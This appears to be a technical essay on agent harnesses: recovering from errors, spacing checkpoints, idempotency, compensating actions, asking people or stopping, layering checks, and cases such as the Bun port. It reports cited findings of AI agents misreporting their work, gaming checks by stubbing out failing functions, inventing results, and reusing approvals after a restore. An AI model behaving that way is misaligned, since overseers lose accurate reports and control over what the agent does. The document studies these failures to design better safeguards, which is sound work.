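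Running a task several times is easy when the output is a document or code. Ten agents can each write a report or patch, and the harness can keep one and delete the other nine without affecting anyone. The verifier can also open, recalculate or test a finished file as often as necessary.

Running the whole task several times doesn't work when agents take live actions, because ten attempts to handle a refund could pay the customer ten times. A simulated copy of the payment system would prevent the extra payments, but it couldn't show how the real customer would respond to each agent's questions. A harness can still have several agents draft the refund request, then choose one draft and send only that one.

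Even a good copy can go out of date. If customers place orders while ten migrations run overnight, the chosen database will lack those orders. The harness then has to apply the missing changes and check the records again before anyone uses the new database.

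## What to do when a check finds an error

The right response to a failed check depends on what caused the error and what it has already changed. If a check rejects some of the migration agent's work, the harness has seven main options:

| Response | When it fits | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Resample the step | The step has had no effect yet, and the error was a chance slip | The agent gives the same wrong answer every time |
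| Retry in a fresh context | Earlier mistakes fill the agent's context | The new context leaves out something the agent needs |
| Revise a belief and replan | The plan depends on something false | The agent changes the plan but keeps the belief |
| Return to a checkpoint | The error has spread through files or records that the harness can restore | The saved state already contains the error |
| Compensate | The action changed an outside system that offers an opposite action, such as a refund | The opposite action fails or undoes only part of the harm |
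| Ask a person | The agent lacks information or authority | The person has too little evidence to decide |
| Stop | No safe way forward remains | The agent leaves work half done and doesn't report it |

### Correcting the belief behind an error

Suppose the migration agent sees that customer 4471 has a balance of 125.00 and concludes that the old database stores every balance in dollars, but customers who came from an acquired company have balances in cents. The agent multiplies every balance by 100 to convert it to cents, and a check against recent invoices finds that the acquired customers' balances are a hundred times too high.

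The agent deletes the records and converts them again in smaller batches. When the check fails again, the agent attributes the failure to the import tool and tries another one. Both plans repeat the error because they still multiply every balance by 100.

To fix this, the agent has to compare its belief about the currency unit with an invoice from the acquired company. It must then correct the belief and redo every conversion that relied on it, including those that no check has rejected yet. A fresh context won't help if the harness copies the false belief into it.

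This pattern was common in the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, where no response fully removed the wrong state. They judged that restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or a stopping rule, so a restored agent would have repeated it.

They also illustrate the value of recovery with invented probabilities. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of picking up an error, and a run with an error has a 5% chance of failing permanently. If agents never recover, about 5% of runs are error-free after 100 steps. If a run with an error has a 25% chance of recovering at each step, the error-free share rises to about 58%. Replanning around a false belief doesn't raise the chance of recovery, however often the agent does it.

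### How agents respond to failed tools

Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, tested how well agents notice faults and recover from them. The agents worked on 24 tasks from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, which simulates services such as travel booking and a file system. They ran on six models, a reasoning version and an ordinary version from each of the Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen families.

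Of the 1,920 trials, 384 had no planned fault and the rest had one. In three kinds of fault, the agent received an explicit error because a tool had timed out, had disappeared or had a renamed parameter. In the fourth, the tool returned a wrong value in the right format, such as a number 20% to 60% off. Kraishan excluded 226 trials in which the fault never occurred, mostly because the agent didn't call the affected tool.

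A language model read the agent's next message and judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. This judge agreed with a human on 86% of 92 trials. A run counted as recovered if it ended in the same state as a fault-free run by the same model.

| Fault | Agent treated the result as a problem | Run ended in the expected state |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8% | 63.3% |
| Timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% |
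| Missing tool | 91.2% | 39.9% |
| Renamed parameter | 91.2% | 59.2% |
| Wrong value | 58.8% | 60.4% |

Even without faults, two runs of the same task matched just 63.3% of the time, so only the missing tool clearly lowered recovery. The result for wrong values may overstate recovery, because an agent can report a wrong number to the user and still leave the environment in the expected state.

Kraishan found that agents recovered about as often when they noticed a problem (55.6% of trials) as when they didn't (55.7%). Within each kind of fault, agents recovered more often when they noticed the problem, but this link weakened once Kraishan also accounted for differences between models.

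The reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often than the ordinary ones but changed their next action 10.4 points more often. Both groups recovered about equally often. The comparison counted a fault as noticed only if the model mentioned it, which may have put the reasoning models at a disadvantage. It also covers only three pairs of models, none of them among the strongest in late 2026.

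Kraishan also told the two Claude models to check briefly whether each tool result was what they expected. The instruction made no measurable difference. The agents noticed 60.6% of the wrong values without it and 59.6% with it, so a general reminder is a poor substitute for a separate check.

A warning can be more useful when it tells the agent how to recover. In *Outcome Monitors* (2026), agents completed more tasks when a warning about a faulty result listed the tools they could use to recover. Without the list, the same warning had no detectable benefit. If a check rejects migrated balances, for example, its message could suggest reading an invoice or asking the finance department.

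### How far apart to place checkpoints

Suppose the harness checks the agent's work after every k steps. If the work passes, the harness saves a checkpoint. If it fails, the harness returns to the previous checkpoint and the agent repeats all k steps. Suppose also that each check takes as much work as v steps and is always correct.

The agent gets all k steps right with probability p^k, so it needs 1/p^k attempts on average. Each attempt costs k + v, and a task of s steps has s/k such segments. The expected total cost, in steps, is therefore

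s(1 + v/k) / p^k

For 1,000 steps with p = 0.99 and v = 5, the formula gives:

| Steps between checks | Expected total cost |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6,061 |
| 5 | 2,103 |
| 10 | 1,659 |
| 20 | 1,528 |
| 40 | 1,682 |
| 100 | 2,869 |
| 1,000 | 23 million |

Frequent checks cost too much in themselves, while long segments fail more often and waste more work when they do. Setting the derivative of the cost to zero gives k(k + v) = −v / ln p, so the best interval is

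k = (−v + √(v² − 4v / ln p)) / 2

Here k is 19.9, so checking every 20 steps is very close to optimal. At p = 0.999, the best interval is 68 steps and the total work is equivalent to about 1,150 steps.

When errors are rare and checks take little work, the best interval is roughly √(v/(1 − p)), or 22 steps in this example. A formula from 1974, discussed in *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (2024), has an extra factor of 2 under the square root and would give 32. It differs because it is for computer crashes, which stop the work immediately and waste half a segment on average. An agent's error stays hidden until the next check, so the whole segment is wasted.

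Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, derived a formula for the best interval and tested it on GPT-6 Astra. They correctly forecast the cheapest interval at every price of checking they tried. A separate comparison of checkpoint policies used a program to check each segment, so it doesn't show how well the approach works with a judge that makes mistakes.

If the check misses a share m of the wrong segments and rejects a share f of the right ones, it accepts an attempt with probability

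A = p^k(1 − f) + (1 − p^k)m

The total work becomes s(1 + v/k)/A, and an accepted segment is right with probability p^k(1 − f)/A. With m = 10%, f = 5% and a check every 20 steps, the work rises only slightly, to 1,572 steps, but the chance that all 50 segments are right drops from 100% to 31%. Checking every five steps would raise this chance only to 34% and increase the work to about 2,200 steps. Lowering the miss rate m to 1% instead would raise the chance to 89%.

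If a check misses an error, the harness saves the error in a checkpoint. If a later check finds it, the harness needs a checkpoint from before the error. Aupy, Benoit and colleagues (2013) point out in *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* that a system that keeps only a few checkpoints may no longer have one without the error.

The calculation also assumes that attempts are independent. If they are, and p = 0.99, a 20-step segment fails 18% of the time, and only about 5% of 1,000-step runs would include a segment that fails four times in a row. Four straight failures therefore suggest that the agent has a false belief or that a step is unusually hard. The harness should then try something else or, like Afoud and Wu's controller, stop and report where the run failed.

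### Why a restored agent can pay twice

Restoring a checkpoint doesn't undo what the agent has done in outside systems. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that transfers $500 and then crashes. The harness restores it to a checkpoint from before the transfer, so the agent has no record of the payment and pays again.

Many services guard against repeated actions with an idempotency key, a unique reference attached to each request. If a second request has the same key, the service returns the original result without repeating the action. Ordinary software can resend the same request, but a restored agent writes a new one and may give it a new key. A bank would then treat a repeated payment request as a separate payment. Setting the model's temperature to zero doesn't guarantee the same text, because rounding on the chips that run it can vary.

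Zheng and colleagues tested this on a simulated bank, using Claude Code with Qwen3-32B as the model. The agent paid twice in all 10 runs with a restore and in none of the 10 without one. It created a random reference for each payment, so the result shows that the problem can occur but not how often it does in practice.

A restored agent can also recover an approval it has already used. In both trials with a service that checked only whether the approval was genuine, the agent reused it for a different action. A service that kept a list of used approvals rejected every attempt to reuse one. Someone could exploit either weakness, for example by making the agent crash after a payment.

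Zheng and colleagues found reports of repeated actions or similar problems for all 12 agent frameworks they surveyed. None of the frameworks guaranteed that a tool call would take effect exactly once.

The proposed remedy, ACRFence, would sit between the agent and its tools and record every irreversible action. After a restore, a small language model would compare each new request with the record, ignoring details such as reference numbers and times. If the request had the same purpose as a recorded one, ACRFence would return the old result without sending anything. If it differed in substance, for example in the recipient, ACRFence would block it until someone explicitly started a new branch of the run. It would also warn the agent about approvals it had already used.

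The researchers have not yet built ACRFence and acknowledge that the comparing model could make mistakes. For instance, it might mistake an intentional second $500 payment for a repeat.

### Recording an action before taking it

A harness can often avoid this comparison by logging each action before the agent takes it. It stores the exact request and its key somewhere that a restore can't affect, then sends the request and records the result. If the run crashes before the harness records the result, the harness resends the stored request with the same key instead of having the model write a new one.

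*Agent libOS* (2026) points out that the log isn't enough by itself. If the harness crashes after the bank has paid but before recording the result, the log can't show whether the payment happened. The harness can then resend the request safely only if the bank recognises the key.

Without a key, the agent can look for the payment and resend the request only if it finds nothing. Li (2026) proves in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* that this can't always work. A request that times out may be lost or still on its way, and the agent can't tell which unless it arrives. A rule that resends lost requests will therefore also resend some that later arrive. Waiting solves the problem only if the service guarantees a maximum delay.

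Li tested nine models in 25,930 runs with simulated services such as billing, email and software deployment. When a request succeeded but the confirmation was lost, the strongest models repeated the action in 0.5% of runs, because they checked first. When the request was still on its way, they repeated it in 56% of runs. When the network delivered the request twice, 74% of runs ended with a duplicate.

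When every action that changed something accepted a key, agents used keys in 98% of runs, and the share of runs with duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. In that 4%, the agent had left the key out of the first request or changed it when retrying. When software attached the keys automatically, 99% of runs completed every action exactly once. This automation is useful because agents seldom report duplicates. In 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the agent said it had completed the task.

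Keys helped less in *UndoBench* (2026), where they lowered the share of trials with duplicate effects from 53% to 45%. Agents completed 83.5% of tasks when nothing went wrong, but after a fault they recovered in 46.7% of the tasks they could otherwise do.

### Compensating for outside effects

Checks find some errors only after the agent has changed an outside system. Database engineers have dealt with this problem since the 1980s with sagas. A saga divides a long process into small transactions and pairs each one with a compensating transaction that reverses its effect.

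Suppose the migration agent opens a premium account for a customer, charges $20 and sends a confirmation email, then discovers that it chose the wrong customer. The harness can send a correction, refund the $20 and then close the account, working backwards because later actions may depend on earlier ones. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) describes this approach, in which the system stores the compensating actions in a stack and runs the most recently added one first.

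To issue the refund, the harness needs the original payment's number. *SagaLLM* (2025) stores each action's inputs, outputs and context so that the system can reverse it many steps later. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* criticises *SagaLLM* for relying on a language model to find the inputs for compensating actions, because the model might invent one. Reading the payment number directly from the log avoids that risk.

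Compensating for an error, for example by refunding a mistaken charge, doesn't undo all its effects. The customer may already have paid an overdraft fee because of the charge, and nobody can unsend an email the agent has sent. A refund can also fail or happen twice, so it needs its own idempotency key and log entry.

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes classifying each kind of action in advance as fully reversible, partly reversible or irreversible. Irreversible actions require explicit authorisation. Wang and colleagues describe a system called Cordon that holds messages and other outside effects in an outbox until they pass a check. This suits actions that can wait, but it doesn't help when the agent needs a reply before it can continue.

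### Asking a person or stopping

Current agents are not good at recognising when to ask for help or stop. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. The tasks in each pair differ by a single change, such as a missing detail or conflicting evidence, so the agent should carry out one and refuse or ask for clarification on the other. An agent that always acts or always refuses gets no pairs right.

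Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, getting both tasks right in 59.5% of pairs, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 59.4%. On average, the models were right on 80.6% of the tasks they should have carried out and 59.1% of those they should have declined. They did worst when the evidence conflicted, getting both tasks right in only 28% of pairs. The models were no better at declining when the task would change data than when it only asked for information.

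The timing of the decision matters too. In one task, seven models cancelled a flight before noticing that the customer's rebooking instructions contradicted each other. In the tasks where the reason to stop appeared only during the run, 74% of the failures came after the agent had seen that reason in a tool result. A harness can prevent some of this harm by requiring the agent to find a suitable new flight before it cancels the old one.

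Liu and colleagues used language models to generate the tasks and ran each task once per model. Human reviewers judged 94% to 98% of a sample of the tasks to be well designed. The tests don't include models released after July 2026, and newer models won't necessarily do better. Successive Claude and Gemini models improved at declining to act, but newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models got worse at it as they got better at acting.

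An agent should ask a person when the expected loss from acting exceeds the cost of asking. If a wrong payment would cost $500 and a question takes $5 of someone's time, the agent should ask whenever its chance of being wrong is above 1%. That chance is hard to estimate for a particular action, and an agent's average accuracy doesn't show how well the agent can estimate it. Wang and colleagues cite two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 points. To reach the same reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's.

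The person also needs enough evidence to answer. In another study that Wang and colleagues cite, 36 people supervising a coding agent felt confident but missed hidden defects because they made only generic checks. A question about the migrated balances should therefore include the disputed record, the invoice that contradicts it and the agent's proposed change.

If the agent has to stop, it should say so. Liu and colleagues' tests included runs where agents should have declined. In 17.8% of those runs, the agents took no harmful action but didn't clearly refuse or ask for clarification. In another 2.6%, they acted and then claimed they hadn't. The harness can write a more reliable report from its own log, listing the actions that succeeded, those it compensated for and those whose outcome is still unknown.

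## Combining the methods in a working system

Suppose the migration agent moves its 20,000 customer records in 300 steps. It uses 20 steps to write a conversion program, 60 to make decisions with short answers, such as whether two records describe the same person, and 200 to load the records in batches of 100. In the last 20 steps, it instructs a payment company to charge customers through the new system, 1,000 at a time, and it can't take those instructions back.

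The probabilities and prices in this example are invented. The agent gets 1% of the loading steps and 2% of the other steps wrong, each step costs 10 cents, and one uncorrected error ruins the migration. Without checks, the run costs $30 and succeeds 1.8% of the time.

### Adding the checks one at a time

Rules and tests come first because they take almost no compute to run. Suppose they catch 95% of the loading errors, half of the errors in payment instructions, and none of the errors in the decisions and the program, which come from the agent misunderstanding the old data. If the harness repairs every error they catch, the success rate rises to 15%.

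A judge can check the steps that rules can't. Suppose it catches 80% of errors, rejects 5% of correct steps and costs 5 cents per verdict. On the 80 decision and programming steps, it would catch 1.3 errors on average and raise 3.9 false alarms. On the 200 loading steps, where only 0.1 errors remain on average after the rule checks, it would raise about 125 false alarms for every error it caught.

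If the harness resamples rejected steps, judging the loading steps would raise the success rate by five percentage points for about $12. If the agent revises its work in response to criticism, judging those steps does more harm than good once the agent spoils 1% of the correct steps it revises. For the decisions and the program, the agent would have to spoil a third of the correct steps it revises before judging did more harm than good. The harness therefore uses the judge only for decisions, programming and payment instructions, which raises the success rate to 63%.

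Voting suits the 60 decisions because their answers are short enough for software to compare. The harness asks the agent for two answers to each decision, and for a third only if the first two differ. Suppose half of the agent's errors are slips that vary from sample to sample, and half are misreadings that it repeats every time. Voting would then remove nearly all the slips, and the success rate would reach 71%.

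The payment instructions prevent the agent from repeating the whole migration, but it can write the conversion program three times. The harness runs all three versions on the old records and has the agent investigate any difference in their outputs. If this halves the errors left in the program, the success rate rises to 74%.

Before the first payment instruction, the harness compares the new records with old invoices. Suppose this exposes half of the remaining errors in the loading, the decisions and the program. The harness then returns to a checkpoint from before the error. Checkpoints are about 20 steps apart, so the repeated work adds only cents on average.

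Finally, a person approves each payment instruction, at $5 each, and catches three-quarters of the wrong ones.

| Addition (illustrative numbers) | Chance of success | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 1.8% | $30 |
| Rules and tests | 15% | $30 |
| Judge on 100 steps | 63% | $36 |
| Voting on 60 decisions | 71% | $42 |
| Three versions of the program | 74% | $49 |
| Comparison with invoices | 84% | $49 |
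| Approval of 20 payment instructions | 87% | $149 |

Approval can be worth its cost when a mistake can't be undone, as with a wrong payment instruction. It triples the cost and adds less than three points of success, the least improvement for the money in the table, so it is harder to justify for a conversion that can be repeated if it fails. If each wrong payment instruction costs the company $10,000, approval lowers the expected loss from $400 to $100, saving $300 for the $100 it costs.

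The costs exclude the work of writing the rules and setting up the judge, and success depends heavily on the judge's setup. Adding a judge that missed 40% of errors would raise success only to 44%, rather than 63%. *Veritas* (2026) reports that, with the same model, a measure of verifier quality on τ²-bench ranged from 0.16 to 0.73 depending on the harness.

### Checks that miss the same errors

If two checks each miss 20% of errors independently, only 4% get past both. If they miss the same errors, 20% still get through and the second check is worthless. In general, when each check misses a share m and the correlation between their misses is c, the share that escapes both is

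m² + c·m(1 − m)

If m = 20% and c = 0.4, then 10.4% of errors get past both checks. The second check therefore cuts the number of errors that get through by about half, whereas an independent one would cut it by four-fifths.

How much voting helps in the migration depends on this overlap. The 71% figure is for a judge that catches misreadings as often as slips. If the judge instead caught every slip but only 60% of the misreadings, it would still catch 80% of errors overall. But every error it missed would be a misreading, which the agent repeats in every vote, so success would stay at 63% and the $6 spent on voting would be wasted. The invoices would still help, because they contain evidence that neither the agent nor the judge has used.

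*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) measured how often two reviewers of a scientific paper made the same criticism of the same part of it. Two AI reviewers did so 20.9% of the time, a human and an AI 5.1%, and two humans 3.4%. These figures suggest that a person adds more to an AI judge than a second AI judge does, though they cover only what reviewers found, and what reviewers missed may overlap differently. A designer can measure that overlap directly by running both checks on the same labelled errors and counting the errors that both miss.

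### What the same money would buy elsewhere

Most of the additions in the migration raise its cost, so a higher success rate doesn't show that they were the best use of the money. Suppose another model costs 35% more per step and makes half as many errors. With only the rules and the judge, it would succeed 79% of the time for $49. The original agent needs voting and three versions of the program to reach 74% at that price. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026) similarly notes that earlier studies found the reported gains from self-correction depended on the quality of the feedback and the cost of the extra attempts.

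Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, made such a comparison for harness evolution, in which a model reads the records of earlier runs, rewrites the agent's prompts, tools, memory or checks, and tries again. Earlier studies had reported gains from this method but had not compared it with giving the original agent the same number of attempts.

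The researchers gave each method five attempts at each of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1. They used Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini and averaged two runs. In one setting, the agent had no access to the tests and had to rely on its own judgement. In the other, the tests gave feedback and picked out a successful attempt if there was one:

| Method | Without tests | With tests |
|---|---|---|
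| One attempt with the original harness | 68.2% | 67.6% |
| Five separate attempts | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Five attempts, each revising the last | 69.3% | 87.1% |
| Harness evolved on all the tasks | 67.4% | 79.0% |
| Harness rewritten for each task | 71.8% | 85.6% |

Neither way of changing the harness beat the best use of repeated attempts. With tests, a single attempt with an evolved harness succeeded 69.7% of the time, so most of the rise to 79.0% came from repeated attempts. When the researchers evolved the harness on 45 tasks, chose a version on 10 more and tested it on the other 34, it averaged 63.2%, the same as the original harness.

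Gaps of a few points could be due to chance with so few tasks. The budgets match only in the number of attempts. Harness evolution uses extra computation to analyse the runs and rewrite the harness, and counting that would make it look worse on this benchmark.

The result was different for long games with unfamiliar rules. ARC-AGI-3 scores how efficiently an agent plays compared with people. On its 25 public games, rewriting the harness during play raised Claude Opus 4.8's score from 43.3 to 77.5 and GPT-5.6 Terra's from 21.1 to 38.2. Agents could take up to 2,000 actions with or without the rewriting. The agents wrote tools, such as one that compares successive game frames. The gains were smaller on five simulation games from EdgeBench, where Opus rose from 48.3 to 54.7 and GPT-5.4 from 45.9 to 49.8.

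Wang, Zhu and colleagues suggest that these games leave more room for improvement and give detailed feedback, whereas a command line and a short prompt are enough for most solvable Terminal-Bench tasks. The game comparison used the best score reached during a run, which is reasonable for a game but not for a migration that sends payment instructions while it runs.

A second comparison at equal budgets also found little difference. In *Where Does Harness-Optimization Value Live?* (2026), an evolved harness solved 65.7% of tasks on ALFWorld, a benchmark of simulated household tasks, and the original solved 64.2%, a difference of two tasks.

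### Long-running systems at Anthropic and Cursor

Companies that build coding agents have published accounts of much longer runs. They are reporting on their own systems, and none of the accounts includes a comparison at equal cost.

Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) deals with projects too large for one context. The agent works in sessions that each start with no memory of the last. A summary of the same title lists three failures. Agents tried to do too much at once and left half-finished code, later sessions saw earlier progress and declared the project complete, and agents marked features as done without testing them end to end. According to Public Notes' *TL;DR*, Anthropic's solution begins with a session that writes a setup script, a progress log and a first saved version of the code. Later sessions can then recover the project's state from files.

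*Harness design for long-running application development* (Rajasekaran, 2026) describes a later Anthropic system with three agents. One turns a short request into a specification, another writes the application, and the third evaluates it. According to OEGlobal's *Anthropic details multi-agent harness for long-running applications*, the evaluator operates the running application through a browser tool and grades it against set criteria. Anthropic separated the roles because agents that judged their own work consistently overrated it.

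*How Anthropic Builds AI Agents That Don't Fall Apart* reports that a single prompt produced a decent prototype in 20 minutes for $9, while the three agents produced a working application in 6 hours for $200. For $200, Anthropic could have run the single prompt 22 times and had the evaluator pick the best result, or let one agent work for much longer. Without comparisons with these alternatives, the example shows that the larger system can do better, but not that dividing the work into roles is the reason.

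A harness can also become outdated. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks early as it approached its context limit, so Anthropic added context resets. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* uses these resets as an example of a feature based on an assumption that went out of date when the company moved the same harness to Claude Opus 4.5. Checks need retesting for the same reason when the model changes.

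Cursor, which makes a code editor, ran hundreds of agents on a single project. Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that the agents wrote over a million lines of code. Willison (2026), in a post with the same title, describes the final arrangement, in which planners created tasks, workers carried them out, and a judge decided at the end of each cycle whether the project was complete.

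Earlier arrangements had failed. ZenML reports that when all the agents had equal roles, they delayed one another by locking shared files and avoided risky changes. The Decoder adds that an agent responsible for resolving conflicts between workers created more bottlenecks than it removed.

The best-known result was a web browser that the agents built in a week. Cursor's chief executive says it "kind of works" (Goldman, 2026, *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*). A judge that decides whether agents should continue can keep them from stopping too early, but a million lines of code don't show that a browser displays pages correctly.

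### The Bun port

Jarred Sumner's port of Bun had much stronger checks. Bun is a program that runs JavaScript, and Sumner, its creator, wanted to move it from the programming language Zig to Rust, whose compiler catches many memory errors. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) reports that Claude translated 535,496 lines of Zig in 11 days under his supervision. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once, and the work cost about $165,000. Sumner estimates that three engineers would have needed a year.

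The work went through three kinds of checks. Two reviewers, also copies of Claude, read every change without seeing the reasoning of the agent that wrote it, and had to look for reasons it was wrong. The Rust compiler then produced a list of about 16,000 errors for the agents to fix. The last check was Bun's existing test suite, which had more than a million assertions and could test both versions because it was written in TypeScript. Sumner confirmed that the tests were really running, and merged the port after every test passed on six platforms.

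The reviewers caught errors that the compiler accepted. In one case, the new code freed a block of memory while another library was still using it, and that library would later have freed it again. Sumner credits the reviewers' separate contexts for catching these errors, but he didn't test the same reviewers without separate contexts.

Agents that shared a working folder overwrote one another's changes. When Sumner asked them to make the code compile, some replaced the faulty functions with empty ones. In response, he changed the instructions for all the agents instead of correcting each result by hand. He had tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448.

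The port still introduced 19 known regressions, which the team has fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, one line updated a list of files inside an assertion, a statement that checks whether something is true. Zig runs the code inside that assertion in every build, but the Rust version is removed from release builds, so the update stopped happening for users. The faithful translation looked right to the agent and the reviewers, and the tests didn't catch the error either.

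Sumner has an interest in the result because he works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and used an unreleased Anthropic model. Outside evidence supports one part of his account, that the port is in wide use. Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files inside the released Claude Code program, but this doesn't show how many faults remain.

Bun was also an unusually suitable project because the old program defined the correct behaviour and its developers had spent years writing the tests. A company that wants a new application has no existing program to compare it with and no tests already written.

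### Research without a test for success

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, studied work for which nobody can write such a test. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent using Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model calls and extra computing power for experiments. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

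The agents did all the engineering. They repaired failing computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Subagents invented or misreported results in five cases, and the main agent, which had instructions to double-check such work, caught them all. But the researchers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. They criticised the choice of data and experiments and found that the conclusions didn't follow from the evidence. In one paper, the agent tried a few signals without success and concluded that no useful signal existed.

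AI reviewers had found many of the same faults. The agents' own review process did not recommend acceptance in any round. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again with a different approach. The most serious criticisms appeared among many minor ones, and the agents gave both similar weight. Both agents also gave too much weight to the most lenient of three outside review tools. They finished with more than half of their budget for model calls unspent.

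The feedback in the Bun port was easier to act on. A compiler error identifies a line to change, and the agent can run the compiler again to check whether the change worked. When a reviewer says an experiment is poorly designed, the agent still has to find a better design. Even a good judge is of limited use if the agent can't fix the problems it finds. How good these reviewers were is also unclear, because both papers deserved rejection and reviewers that rejected everything would have looked equally accurate.

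Two papers are a small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written them, and the graders also had their own answers to the same questions. The lead researchers acknowledge that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex harness produced similar failures, although that agent ran out of money in two days. Kirgis and colleagues also asked Claude Fable 5 to improve the harness after early trials. The model made broad changes based on single examples, and none seemed to address the main problems.

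### The load on human reviewers

When software can't tell whether work is good, people have to review it, but agents can produce work faster than people can read it. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests each engineer merged. A pull request is a proposed code change that a colleague normally reviews before it becomes part of the product.

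By April 2026, the average developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025, and the company labelled about 90% of them as written by AI. The total number of pull requests had grown 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by software rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a written comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%, and people continued to approve about half of pull requests without comment.

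The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But He and colleagues had no data on outages or how hard the code will be to maintain, and faults may take longer to appear than their study lasted. They also studied a single company with unlimited access to AI tools, so the shift may be smaller elsewhere.

The $5 approvals in the migration are based on the assumption that the person opens the evidence and catches three-quarters of the wrong payment instructions. All 20 approvals cost $100, so they pay for themselves only if the person catches at least a quarter of the wrong instructions. Someone with twice as many requests to approve may catch fewer than that, but the harness would still record 20 approvals.
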